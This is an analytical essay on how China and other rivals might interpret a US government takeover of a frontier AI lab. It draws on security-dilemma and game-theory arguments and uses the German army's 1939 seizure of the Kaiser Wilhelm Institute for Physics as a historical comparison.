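# How rival states would read a government seizure of a leading AI lab

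## What a seizure would be and what a rival would have to infer

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day. In 2026 the American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Several of them openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person at nearly all of it. Some people propose that a government, usually the US government, should take over such a company to stop a dangerous development or win a race. A common worry is that China would read the takeover as the start of a military contest and do everything it could to catch up. Whether China would do so depends on what the government takes and what observers abroad could infer.

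Much of a frontier lab is industrial infrastructure, such as land, power supply and halls full of specialised chips. Its most valuable product is a file containing the model's weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The rest of the lab is its staff. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the former lab engineer jhallard writes that no lab has a dependable method for producing a leading model, and that whether a lab leads or trails depends on a handful of researchers who can move to a competitor whenever they like. A government can post guards at a data centre within a day, but it is much less clear that it can seize what those researchers know.

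### From reporting duties to ownership

A seizure, also called a takeover or nationalization, happens when a government takes control of a private AI company's decisions, with or without taking ownership. Soft nationalization stops short of this, because the company stays private while the government gets what it wants through contracts, licences, reporting duties and release orders. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from June 2026, describes the likely American route in stages. The government first asks for information such as test results and the locations of large computing clusters. It then demands a say over training runs and releases. Later stages include classified development work, secure sites and a government claim on the company's computing capacity. Formal seizure becomes a serious option only if all these steps fail, or after a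 crisis.

American officials have already tried measures milder than seizure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recounts that a 2023 Biden administration order required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, along with their safety plans and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. The Trump administration revoked that order in January 2025. Its own executive order of June 2026 asks companies to submit their strongest models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* describes two more forceful interventions. OpenAI, at the administration's request, at first showed its model GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, and Anthropic shut off its most advanced models under a government order.

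The government's ownership share in a lab is a poor guide to how much control it has. OpenAI has floated a 5 percent government stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders has filed a bill to put 50 percent of the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund, as Tom's Hardware reported. The government already holds 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel. A 5 percent stake would bring the government money but little say, while a release order lets it decide whether the product ships without owning any shares.

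Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US government could get nearly everything a seizure would give it without owning a lab. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control how the supplies for those contracts are distributed. On a literal reading, the government could direct so much computing power into its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though this probably would not work without the approval of Congress or the courts. Control depends even less on ownership in China. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing steers its labs through filing rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to own them.

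### Two motives, the same first steps

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington further along: a model that crosses a recognised threshold in a field such as hacking or biology; a training run that officials learn about too late; armed forces that have come to depend on a model; and a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough. Washington would be responding to fear of the technology in some of these cases and to fear of China in others.

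A government might seize a lab for safety because it wants to slow, stop or secure AI development, or it might do so to get a decisive capability before its rival. These aims are nearly opposite, but the first weeks of either seizure could look much the same from outside.

Officials would want a lab's model guarded whether they thought it dangerous and wanted to stop anyone else from running it, or thought it a winning weapon and wanted to keep their lead. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that companies may be unable to keep a determined state from stealing their weights without government help. Either motive would also justify secrecy, since a research paper can spread a hazard or give away an advantage. Once the work is classified, the staff need security clearances, whatever the work is for. Pooling computing power may be the most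 ambiguous step. By drawing the country's chips into one project, the government prevents reckless training runs elsewhere, but it also gives that project the means for a larger training run than any company could afford.

A government may also have mixed motives for a seizure. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that an American project would most likely aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries, and urges its leaders to keep the option of abandoning that goal if the evidence shows they cannot reach it safely. Such a project would start as a race but might later halt, and foreign observers would have to guess whether it would do so before its own managers had decided.

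American companies have not made it easier for rivals to infer American intentions. The Cairo Review complains that Anthropic's public case combines two claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. A listener in Beijing can then interpret every safety measure as a way of shutting China out. The technology also makes intentions hard to infer. Alan Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, observes that the broad abilities of general-purpose models make it cheap to convert a civilian model to military use, so other states can infer little about a developer's intentions from the fact that it is building one.

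A government may also have motives unrelated to safety or racing. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes President Trump's interest in government stakes to the prospect of profit. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues for turning the two companies into public agencies if investors lose faith in them, a bailout that a rival could mistake for a mobilization.

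### The chain from takeover to race

The claim that a seizure would set off a race packs several claims into one. Written out, it runs:

1. The rival's government learns of the takeover.
2. It concludes that AGI is a military contest.
3. It believes that it can still compete.
4. It answers with a crash program (a state project with first call on money, people and materials), with espionage, with sabotage or with an offer to talk.

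Any of these can fail. A sudden takeover of a famous company would be in the news within hours, but soft nationalization has no specific date, and rivals might never recognize a slow one as an event. A rival may also learn little from a seizure because it already sees the lab's abilities as part of state power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes research on how Chinese military researchers discussed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. They treated a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

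A rival could also explain the seizure by more ordinary motives than a military one, such as money or domestic politics. Patell and Guest consider the fear that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every field of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Even a rival that suspects a military purpose may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Enough doubt on any of these points could keep the rival from drastic action. But Patell and Guest also stress that the fear needs no technical basis, because a perceived threat can be enough to tempt a state into a preventive attack. This is a sharp case of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less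 safe.

Whether the rival can still compete depends on the size of the gap and on what the takeover does to the lab. jhallard put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026, a gap that a government can hope to close. If the gap were too large to close, a crash program would make little sense, and theft, sabotage or a bargain would look better. Coercion could well damage the lab, too. In one scenario jhallard describes, senior researchers quit, investors lose confidence, customers leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. A rival that expected this might do best to carry on as before.

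A rival's possible responses also have different conditions and risks. Espionage works only if the new guards leave a gap. Sabotage risks war. An offer to talk makes sense if the rival thinks the other side would keep a bargain. The Cairo Review expects China to respond more quietly than any of these, at least at first. It suggests that the most important trigger for harder measures at home may be evidence that an American lab has crossed a dangerous threshold. Even then, it expects Beijing to tighten licensing, require government access and direct computing power before any formal takeover, because a blunt takeover could drive the best engineers out of Chinese labs.

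If each of the four steps had a 70 percent chance (an invented figure) of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a chance of 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. This calculation is too simple in at least two ways. A rival could skip a step and invest heavily in AI out of commercial fear, without thinking of war. It could also begin a crash program without an American takeover, in which case a takeover would be responsible only for whatever it added.

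No government has nationalized a frontier lab. In June 2026 the Cairo Review judged that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization", and at the end of October the journalist Spencer Ackerman was still calling for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. The evidence on how a rival would read a seizure is therefore indirect. Some of it is analogy from older state programs, mostly nuclear, where historians can trace what a rival knew and when. The rest comes from the interventions of 2024 to 2026, which resemble a seizure more closely but were much milder.

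### Who does the reading

"The rival" is shorthand for people who look at different evidence and want different things. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany and how American officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied on what they already believed and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting their opponents. Reagan's private talks with Mikhail Gorbachev helped change his mind about Soviet aims. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same Soviet concessions, which required real sacrifices, but did not change his view.

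Intelligence services, by contrast, counted weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated from the pace of rearmament that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war began in September 1939.

Both governments in these cases were democracies, and the Chinese leadership may well work differently. If the pattern carries over, Beijing's analysts and its top leaders would assess a takeover differently. Analysts who count chips and power stations would report a jump in American capability as soon as Washington pooled its computing power, whatever the reason. The top leaders would weigh that report against their existing view of Washington and what the American president had told them in person.

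Scientists could catch things that both groups miss. An AI researcher in Beijing knows which American teams matter, and would notice if they stopped publishing or switched to other work. But researchers also need to fund their laboratories, and a foreign threat is a good argument for more money.

CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, warned in 2023 that the private firms leading AI may have different motives from their home states. A Chinese AI company, for example, might see an American seizure as a commercial opportunity. According to the Cairo Review, American interference with model releases may send foreign customers to Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download.

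### Signals and indices

All of these readers have to decide which evidence to trust. Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals from indices. As Jack Snyder summarizes it in *Robert Jervis*, a signal is an easily made expression of what an actor intends, while an index is evidence that is too hard to fake or is inherent in what the actor is. An honest state and a dishonest one can send the same signal.

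A dinner guest who praises the cooking sends a signal, since a polite guest who hated it would say the same thing. The host learns more from whether the guest takes a second helping, which is an index. It stops being an index once the guest realises that the host is watching, because the guest may then take more just to be polite.

What counts as an index depends on the observer's theory of the world. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest. Officials who believe that governments start wars to distract their citizens will take riots in a rival's cities as a warning of aggression, while those who reject that theory will consider the riots an unreliable guide to the rival's plans. The same is true of a seizure. An announcement that the government has taken over a lab for safety is a signal, and a government intent on racing would have good reason to make the same announcement. Soldiers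 around the data centres come closer to an index, because protection on that scale is expensive and hard to stage. But they are an index of how much the government values the lab, and it would value the lab highly whether its motive was safety or racing.

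## Two theories of how states answer a rival's build-up

Political scientists have two theories of how states respond to a rival's build-up, and the two lead to opposite advice about a seizure. In the first, states arm mostly from fear, so each side's precautions frighten the other into taking more. In the second, some states arm because they see something to gain, and only firmness stops them. Some historical evidence supports each theory.

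### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. A year later, the British historian Herbert Butterfield described it in *History and Human Relations*. He argued that a government knows it means no harm, forgets that its rival cannot be sure of this, and then mistakes the rival's fear for malice.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, turned this observation into a theory. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states can rarely make themselves safer without threatening other states. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies, whether or not Britain wanted to. No higher authority can make states keep their promises, and even a government that means well today cannot bind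 its successors.

The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, by which Jervis means two things. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attack, and if it takes more, the result is an arms race. The second is whether a country with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait, and if striking first is better, crises turn into wars.

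The other variable is whether observers can tell a defensive build-up from an offensive one. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted merchant ships to carry guns only at the stern, where they would be useless for attack. Most weapons are harder to interpret, and even fortresses can serve offensive aims. Hitler built a line of them, and his foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to change their policies once they saw that France could no longer march into Germany.

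Jervis combines the two variables into four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | A security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe at once |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get a warning | Doubly stable |

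Europe before 1914 came close to the top-left situation. Governments expected a short war, believed that whoever mobilized first would gain an enormous advantage, and acted on those beliefs. Trench warfare showed that defence had been stronger all along. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood the technology they already had, they would have been in the safest of the four situations.

### Where an AI project falls

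An AI project almost certainly belongs in the top row, partly because, as Alan Hickey points out, a civilian model is cheap to convert to military use. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore disagree about how far the same project has shifted the balance of power, and could even go to war with both expecting to win.

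Some nuclear weapons were easier to interpret. Jervis gives the example of submarine-launched missiles, which were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were not the main weapon against other submarines. A state could build as many as it liked without threatening its rival's ability to retaliate. It could also give up research on hunting submarines to show that it did not want to take that ability away. AI has no obvious counterpart, because the same model can patch a network or break into one.

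A seizure could make this worse by removing an innocent explanation for the lab's work. Jervis notes that states worry more about a rival's new transport links if these have no commercial value, since only a military purpose is left. A lab with paying customers has an obvious commercial purpose, which it would lose if the government took it over and closed it to the public.

There is much less agreement about the column. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could help attackers invent biological weapons, find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect espionage to erase any lead before it matters.

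Missile defence belongs in a list of attacking weapons because nuclear deterrence depends on each side's cities being vulnerable. A state that could protect its own cities could attack without fearing retaliation, so an American AI project devoted entirely to missile defence might alarm Beijing more than almost any other.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that fear would lead to a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to destroy a rival's program, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres over apparently harmless activity is hard to imagine. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a government might take such a risk again if it could see that its rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

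Nobody can yet say whether AI favours the attacker or the defender, but the answer may not matter for predicting Beijing's response. If Chinese leaders thought AI favoured the attacker, they would act on that belief, just as European leaders in 1914 acted on their belief that war favoured the attacker.

### Spirals and deterrence

Jervis set out the two theories of how states respond to pressure in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares them. Both explain wars as the result of a policy that a government expected to improve its rival's behaviour but that made it worse.

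In the spiral model, the mistake is to punish the rival. Punishment frightens or angers the rival, which becomes more aggressive. The punishing government then decides that it was too mild and punishes more harshly. In the deterrence model, the mistake is to make a concession. The rival concludes that its threats worked and makes new demands. When the other government finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it and goes too far.

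A seizure is hard to classify because it could be either a build-up or an act of restraint. Suppose Washington takes over a lab and begins a larger training run. If the spiral model is right, Beijing becomes alarmed and spends heavily on its own labs. American officials, who think of themselves as cautious, see this as proof that China was racing all along and tighten their controls on chips. If the deterrence model is right, Beijing considers what it would take to compete with a determined rival and holds back.

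If Washington takes over the lab and stops its training runs, a frightened rival should calm down, provided it believes the runs have stopped. An ambitious rival would see a chance to catch up. A seizure motivated by safety is therefore risky if the deterrence model holds, while one meant to win the race is risky if the spiral model holds.

American officials have assumed before that their good intentions were obvious. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that no nation had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. Acheson agreed, citing the biblical proverb that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Jervis points out that, by this logic, any Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence that the Soviets were planning aggression.

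Spirals can also start without such misunderstandings. In *Three Types of Spirals*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguishes spirals caused by misperception from those in which a government knowingly takes defensive measures that also threaten its rival. Explaining motives can calm a spiral that rests on a mistake, but it does much less when both sides understand each other and have no safer option.

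Which model applies depends mainly on whether the rival is an aggressor and knows it. A government that knows its own aims are predatory assumes that others have noticed, so it sees a concession as weakness. MIT OpenCourseWare adds that some aggressors, such as Kaiser Wilhelm II's Germany, do not think of themselves as aggressors. Conciliation may be safer with them. Concessions are riskier if the rival is strong or if they add to its power.

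Two of these tests favour firmness towards China, because it is already strong and because more computing power or stolen model weights would directly increase what it could do next. But the main test is whether its leaders want more than security, and outsiders cannot judge that with much confidence.

### A game in which trust decides

A small game shows how much can depend on trust. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI projects or race. The payoffs to one of them, in invented units, are:

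| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 1 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in the state's view, that its rival will show restraint. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to the state. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when *p* is 1/2 or more.

At *p* = 0.6, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, so the state restrains. If a rival's seizure of an AI lab lowers *p* to 0.4, restraint is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so the state races. It still prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, but it is less sure that its rival will restrain too.

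This ranking of outcomes is the Stag Hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to chase a rabbit. The best outcome, in which neither side builds, is easy to overlook. A British army memorandum of 1903 on a possible railway race with Russia near the border between Persia and Afghanistan recommended building. It considered what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, but didn't mention the possibility that neither would.

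If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than restraint. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the state races whatever it believes about its rival, so reassurance is useless. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a game of this kind to set out the case for racing, with 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They then reject that case, arguing that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit and that winning may bring less. They allow that a state might be right to race against an opponent certain to do the same, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a state's own conduct affects what its opponent does. Their view is much closer to the Stag Hunt.

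A seizure could change Beijing's payoffs as well as its trust in Washington. Suppose Beijing came to think that being left behind would be ruinous, so that its payoff from holding back while Washington raced was −2 instead of 1. With the other payoffs as in the original game, Beijing would need to be 80 percent sure of American restraint before holding back. At 60 percent it would race, even if its trust in Washington had not fallen.

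Americans had a similar argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. The two sides could have agreed on how likely Moscow was to build the bomb and still disagreed about what to do.

The ranking changes again if both governments believe that a race would probably end with AI that nobody controls. Rendall and colleagues treat this as potentially the worst danger of racing, because hurried developers would have less time for safety research and more reason to loosen restraints. Mutual racing might then be the worst outcome, which would make the game Chicken. Suppose mutual racing is worth 0, racing alone is worth 5, and the other payoffs are as in the table. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, racing is worth 5*p* and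 restraint is worth 1 + 3*p*, so a state races only if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back.

In that game, a promise of restraint could tempt the rival to race. Each side would therefore want to look committed to racing, and taking over a lab would be one way to do so. This calculation is crude because it leaves out how much each side does to make its systems safe, and the harm that an uncontrolled system could do to a country that stayed out of the race.

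The arithmetic cannot show which game Washington and Beijing are playing, because the payoffs are its inputs and the two theories differ on what they are.

### The case for a secured lead

A seizure might discourage a rival from competing at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete hard for a healthy lead in AI. In his view, the country could then give up part of that lead to get safety right, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A seizure could serve this plan, since the government would guard the model weights and pool chips, leaving China with less to gain from trying to catch up.

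Suppose that, in the original game, an American lead cuts China's payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 0.5. Racing is then worth 0.5 + 2.5*p* to China and restraint 1 + 3*p*. Restraint is worth more at every value of *p*, so the lead deters China from racing whatever China believes about American intentions.

The argument's weakness is that the calculation leaves China's payoff for restraining itself alone at 1. An American lead big enough to spoil China's chances in a race is also big enough to use against China if it holds back. If that payoff falls to −2, China must be about 71 percent sure of American restraint before it will restrain itself. So the argument depends on whether the lead damages China's prospects in a race more than it damages China's safety outside one. Jervis's general view is discouraging, because he holds that a state that becomes invulnerable by being stronger than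 others can exploit them, and that they arm in response.

History gives some reason to expect resistance. Jervis (1988) observes in *War and Misperception* that leading powers often underestimate how strongly others will work against them. States also sometimes act despite poor odds. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 even though its army saw only an even chance of victory and its navy expected to lose half its forces.

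Rendall and colleagues have objections specific to AI. They read Aschenbrenner as assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing or disarm it with acceptable losses. They think he also assumes that Washington would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. These objections don't apply to a milder version of the argument, which is that guards who stop a rival from stealing the weights close off one cheap way of catching up without making the model more capable.

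### Greedy states and low forecasts

The political scientist Randall Schweller objected in the 1990s that the security dilemma leaves out the main cause of conflict. If every state wanted only to be safe, he argued, none would have anything to fear. Conflict therefore requires a greedy state, one that wants more than it has for reasons other than safety, or at least the suspicion that one exists. Arming against a state that really is greedy is prudent.

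Jervis raised part of this problem in 1978, when he warned that a government alert to the security dilemma is more likely to mistake an aggressor for a state acting out of fear, as Britain did with Hitler.

Charles Glaser, another political scientist, replied that uncertainty is enough to create the dilemma. A state may face no greedy rival and still be unable to rule one out. A build-up can then do harm even if nobody makes a mistake, because it weakens the other side's defences and gives that side a reason to think the builder is greedy.

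Andrew Kydd used game theory to show how rational states could spiral in this way. Greedy states are more likely to build up their arms, so a build-up gives a sensible observer grounds for suspicion. Kydd was more hopeful that states could escape the spiral, because a state that wants only security can often prove it with a costly signal, a step that a greedy state would be unwilling to take. Two states that want only security should therefore seldom stay enemies for long.

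Cold War records do not settle the dispute. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, concedes that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to press the West over Berlin. That looks like greed, but he cared about Berlin partly because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which looks more like fear. Historians with access to archives still argue over his motives, so analysts in Beijing will find it hard to identify Washington's within weeks of a seizure.

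Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, attacked the theory's factual basis. In the 1960s many critics of the arms race explained it as a cycle of action and reaction. They thought Washington overestimated Soviet forces, built to match its estimate, and so pushed Moscow to build more. In 1974 Wohlstetter compared American forecasts of Soviet deployments with the actual deployments and found that the forecasts had often been too low.

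This is a serious problem for the claim that exaggerated fear drove the American build-up. It is less of a problem for the security dilemma, which can operate even when neither side exaggerates the threat. It also does not explain why Moscow built so much. Soviet planners may have been answering an American lead, seeking one of their own, or following plans that had little to do with the United States. Similarly, if China expanded its AI program after a seizure, the timing alone would not show that the seizure caused the expansion.

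### Whether the race has begun

Rendall and colleagues lean towards the spiral model. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, because at least in public it does not obviously talk or act as if it were, and they do not yet see secrecy or technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. American policy has not been consistent, since Washington has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

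Public behaviour is weak evidence here, because a government that had secretly decided to race might look much the same as one that had not. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, Beijing has not yet decided whether to race, and they warn that it may feel compelled to if the American story takes hold. If Washington presented a seizure as a move to win, it would do much to spread that story.

They would rather Washington share what it learns about keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. No country gains from its rival losing control of a superintelligence, so the United States could have a similar reason to share what a lab under government control learns, though the lab's guards and security clearances would make sharing harder.

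## The German army's takeover of a physics institute in 1939

In the autumn of 1939 the German army took control of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and set it to work on uranium. This is the closest historical case to the seizure of an AI lab. The army took over a leading laboratory that it had not built, in a field whose military uses scientists had only just noticed, and physicists in the United States heard about it within months. Because many of the institute's papers survive, historians can compare what the Americans inferred with what the institute was doing.

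### A takeover that outsiders had feared

The institute was built with American money. According to Macrakis (1989) in *The Rockefeller Foundation and German Physics*, the Rockefeller Foundation promised a grant in 1930, had second thoughts once Hitler was in power, and did not agree to pay until 1935. Its officers had good reason to hesitate, because the army had already turned the chemist Fritz Haber's institute over to chemical weapons. In 1934 the foundation's vice-president, Thomas Appleget, wondered what might become of the physics institute in five years. His colleague Wilbur Tisdale asked Max Planck, president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran both institutes, whether the government might take this one for its own use, and Planck assured him that it would not.

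The government did this five years later. At the end of 1938, chemists at another of the society's Berlin institutes had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. By the end of April 1939, German scientists were telling the army that uranium might make a new kind of explosive, according to The New York Review of Books. By August, Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, had a research program under the physicist Kurt Diebner. When war broke out in September, Ordnance hurried to monopolize the research, according to the historian Mark Walker's *Eine Waffenschmiede* (2005), and taking over the physics institute was one of its main steps.

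The institute's director, Peter Debye, was a Dutch citizen and a Nobel laureate in chemistry. By his own account, quoted in *Peter Debye* (Reiding, 2010), an official of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society told him without warning that he could not enter the laboratory again unless he became a German citizen. He refused, and the education ministry advised him to stay at home and write a book. Debye instead accepted an invitation to lecture at Cornell University and left Berlin on 15 January 1940. Diebner ran the institute in his place. The society resented this, but Walker finds that it objected to Diebner's modest standing as a scientist, not to the weapons research.

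### What reached the Americans

The most famous American warning, Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, came before the takeover. In the summer of 1939 the émigré physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner feared that Belgium, which controlled rich uranium deposits in the Congo, would sell the ore to Germany. According to the Nuclear Museum, they went to Einstein because he knew the Belgian queen, and their plan to contact her grew into the letter to Roosevelt.

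Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) reproduces the letter of 2 August 1939. Einstein wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He added that a Kaiser Wilhelm institute in Berlin was repeating American uranium experiments, and that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, whose father was a senior official in the German foreign ministry, had a post there. Einstein suggested only that the father's connection might explain the ban on sales.

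This was weak evidence, since a government weeks away from starting a war might stop exporting any scarce mineral. But the suspicion was correct, because Ordnance had a uranium program by that month.

News of the takeover travelled through Debye, at least at first. On 7 October 1939 he wrote to Tisdale that the institute had so far done purely scientific work and that the government now wanted to choose what it studied. Debye did not mention uranium in the passage Macrakis quotes.

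On 7 March 1940, five weeks after Debye landed in the United States, Einstein linked the takeover to uranium research in a letter to Alexander Sachs, the economist who had taken the August letter to Roosevelt. He wrote that German uranium research was going on "in great secrecy" and had spread to the physics institute, which the government had taken over. He added that the institute's director had gone on leave, apparently for the rest of the war. Einstein let Sachs decide whether to pass the news on. He didn't name his source, though Debye is an obvious candidate.

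The report was mostly accurate. Its main error was naming Weizsäcker as the project's head instead of Diebner, which made the project sound scientifically stronger than it was. The takeover was alarming because of its link with uranium. A well-informed American would have learned little from a takeover alone, because the Nazi government had already shown with Haber's institute that it was willing to requisition laboratories.

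Americans also had to decide whether to trust Debye. Reiding describes a 1940 FBI file in which Einstein told an agent about an intercepted letter. The letter suggested that Debye knew Hermann Göring well and might secretly represent Berlin. The FBI investigated Debye several times and concluded in 1952 that it had found no espionage. Reiding theorizes that Debye was instead passing information to a British agent in Berlin, though the evidence is circumstantial. A researcher who left a seized AI lab for another country would probably face the same suspicions.

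Messages also changed as people passed them on. In April 1941 the émigré physicist Rudolf Ladenburg wrote to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American government's uranium committee, with news that a colleague had just brought from Berlin. Ladenburg wrote that many German physicists were working intensively on a uranium bomb under Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known theoretical physicist. He added that Heisenberg was trying to slow the work down because he feared what success would mean, but had to obey orders, so the Americans should hurry. Two weeks later Szilard repeated the news to another physicist. In the sentence Walker quotes, Szilard kept the alarming parts, the many physicists and Heisenberg's leadership, but left out the stalling. Walker thinks Heisenberg was not stalling, since his well-documented work shows no sign of delay, but Szilard had no way of knowing that.

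The Germans encouraged ignorance of their uranium work when they found it. In March 1941, Weizsäcker visited Niels Bohr's institute in occupied Copenhagen and reported home that Bohr evidently did not know about the work. Weizsäcker had encouraged him to think there was none.

### What the army did with the institute

The Americans were right about the army's purpose. In the winter of 1939–40, Heisenberg calculated that a reactor could work. He also calculated that nearly pure uranium-235, the rare light form of the metal, would be an explosive many times stronger than any existing one. In July 1940 Weizsäcker added that a reactor would produce a new element, now called plutonium, that could also be used as an explosive and would be easier to separate than uranium-235. He then filed a patent application that mentioned using it in a bomb.

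They were much less accurate about the scale. The institute was the centre of a scattered research program whose members tested small model reactors and competed for materials. In November 1941, Heisenberg estimated that a working reactor would need 5 to 10 tonnes each of uranium metal and heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons and so helps sustain a chain reaction. By June 1942, the most promising apparatus contained about 600 kilograms of uranium metal and 150 litres of heavy water. The army had also drafted two young theorists who did much of the project's calculation, and one of them died in Russia.

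Until late 1941 most Germans thought they were winning, and nobody in authority felt much need for a new weapon. That changed when the advance into Russia stalled. On 5 December Ordnance called in the project's leading scientists and asked, for the first time, when a weapon would be ready and whether it could affect the outcome of the war. Ordnance concluded that neither side would win the war with nuclear weapons, and in 1942 it handed the project to a civilian research council. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society promptly removed Diebner and made Heisenberg director.

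The army controlled the institute for less than three years. Research continued afterward, but the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* notes that Germany never built an industrial program to match the Manhattan Project, the American effort that produced the bomb.

### What moved Washington

The order of events makes it hard to credit the takeover with starting the American program.

| Date | Germany | United States and Britain |
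|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | Army Ordnance has a uranium program | Einstein writes to Roosevelt |
| Autumn 1939 | The army takes over the institute | Roosevelt sets up a uranium committee |
| February 1940 | | The committee receives its first $6,000 |
| March 1940 | | Einstein reports the takeover; Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum |
| July 1941 | | The British MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is feasible |
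| December 1941 | Ordnance asks for a timetable | Washington steps up its effort |
| 1942 | Ordnance gives up the project | The Manhattan Project begins |
| November 1944 | | The Alsos mission finds no German bomb |

Roosevelt created the Briggs committee in response to the August letter, months before Einstein reported the takeover. Its first meeting with the scientists went badly. The army's representative told them it was naive to expect a new weapon to do much for defence, because it usually took two wars to find out whether one was any good. The first grant, $6,000 for experimental materials, also came before Einstein's report.

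Einstein's report of the takeover led to another meeting. On 25 April 1940, seven weeks after the report, he was still pleading for faster work on a larger scale. He discussed a proposal for a nonprofit organisation that would raise money from the government or private donors. This suggests that the government had not read the takeover as the start of a race, since it would then hardly have left its own program to fundraising.

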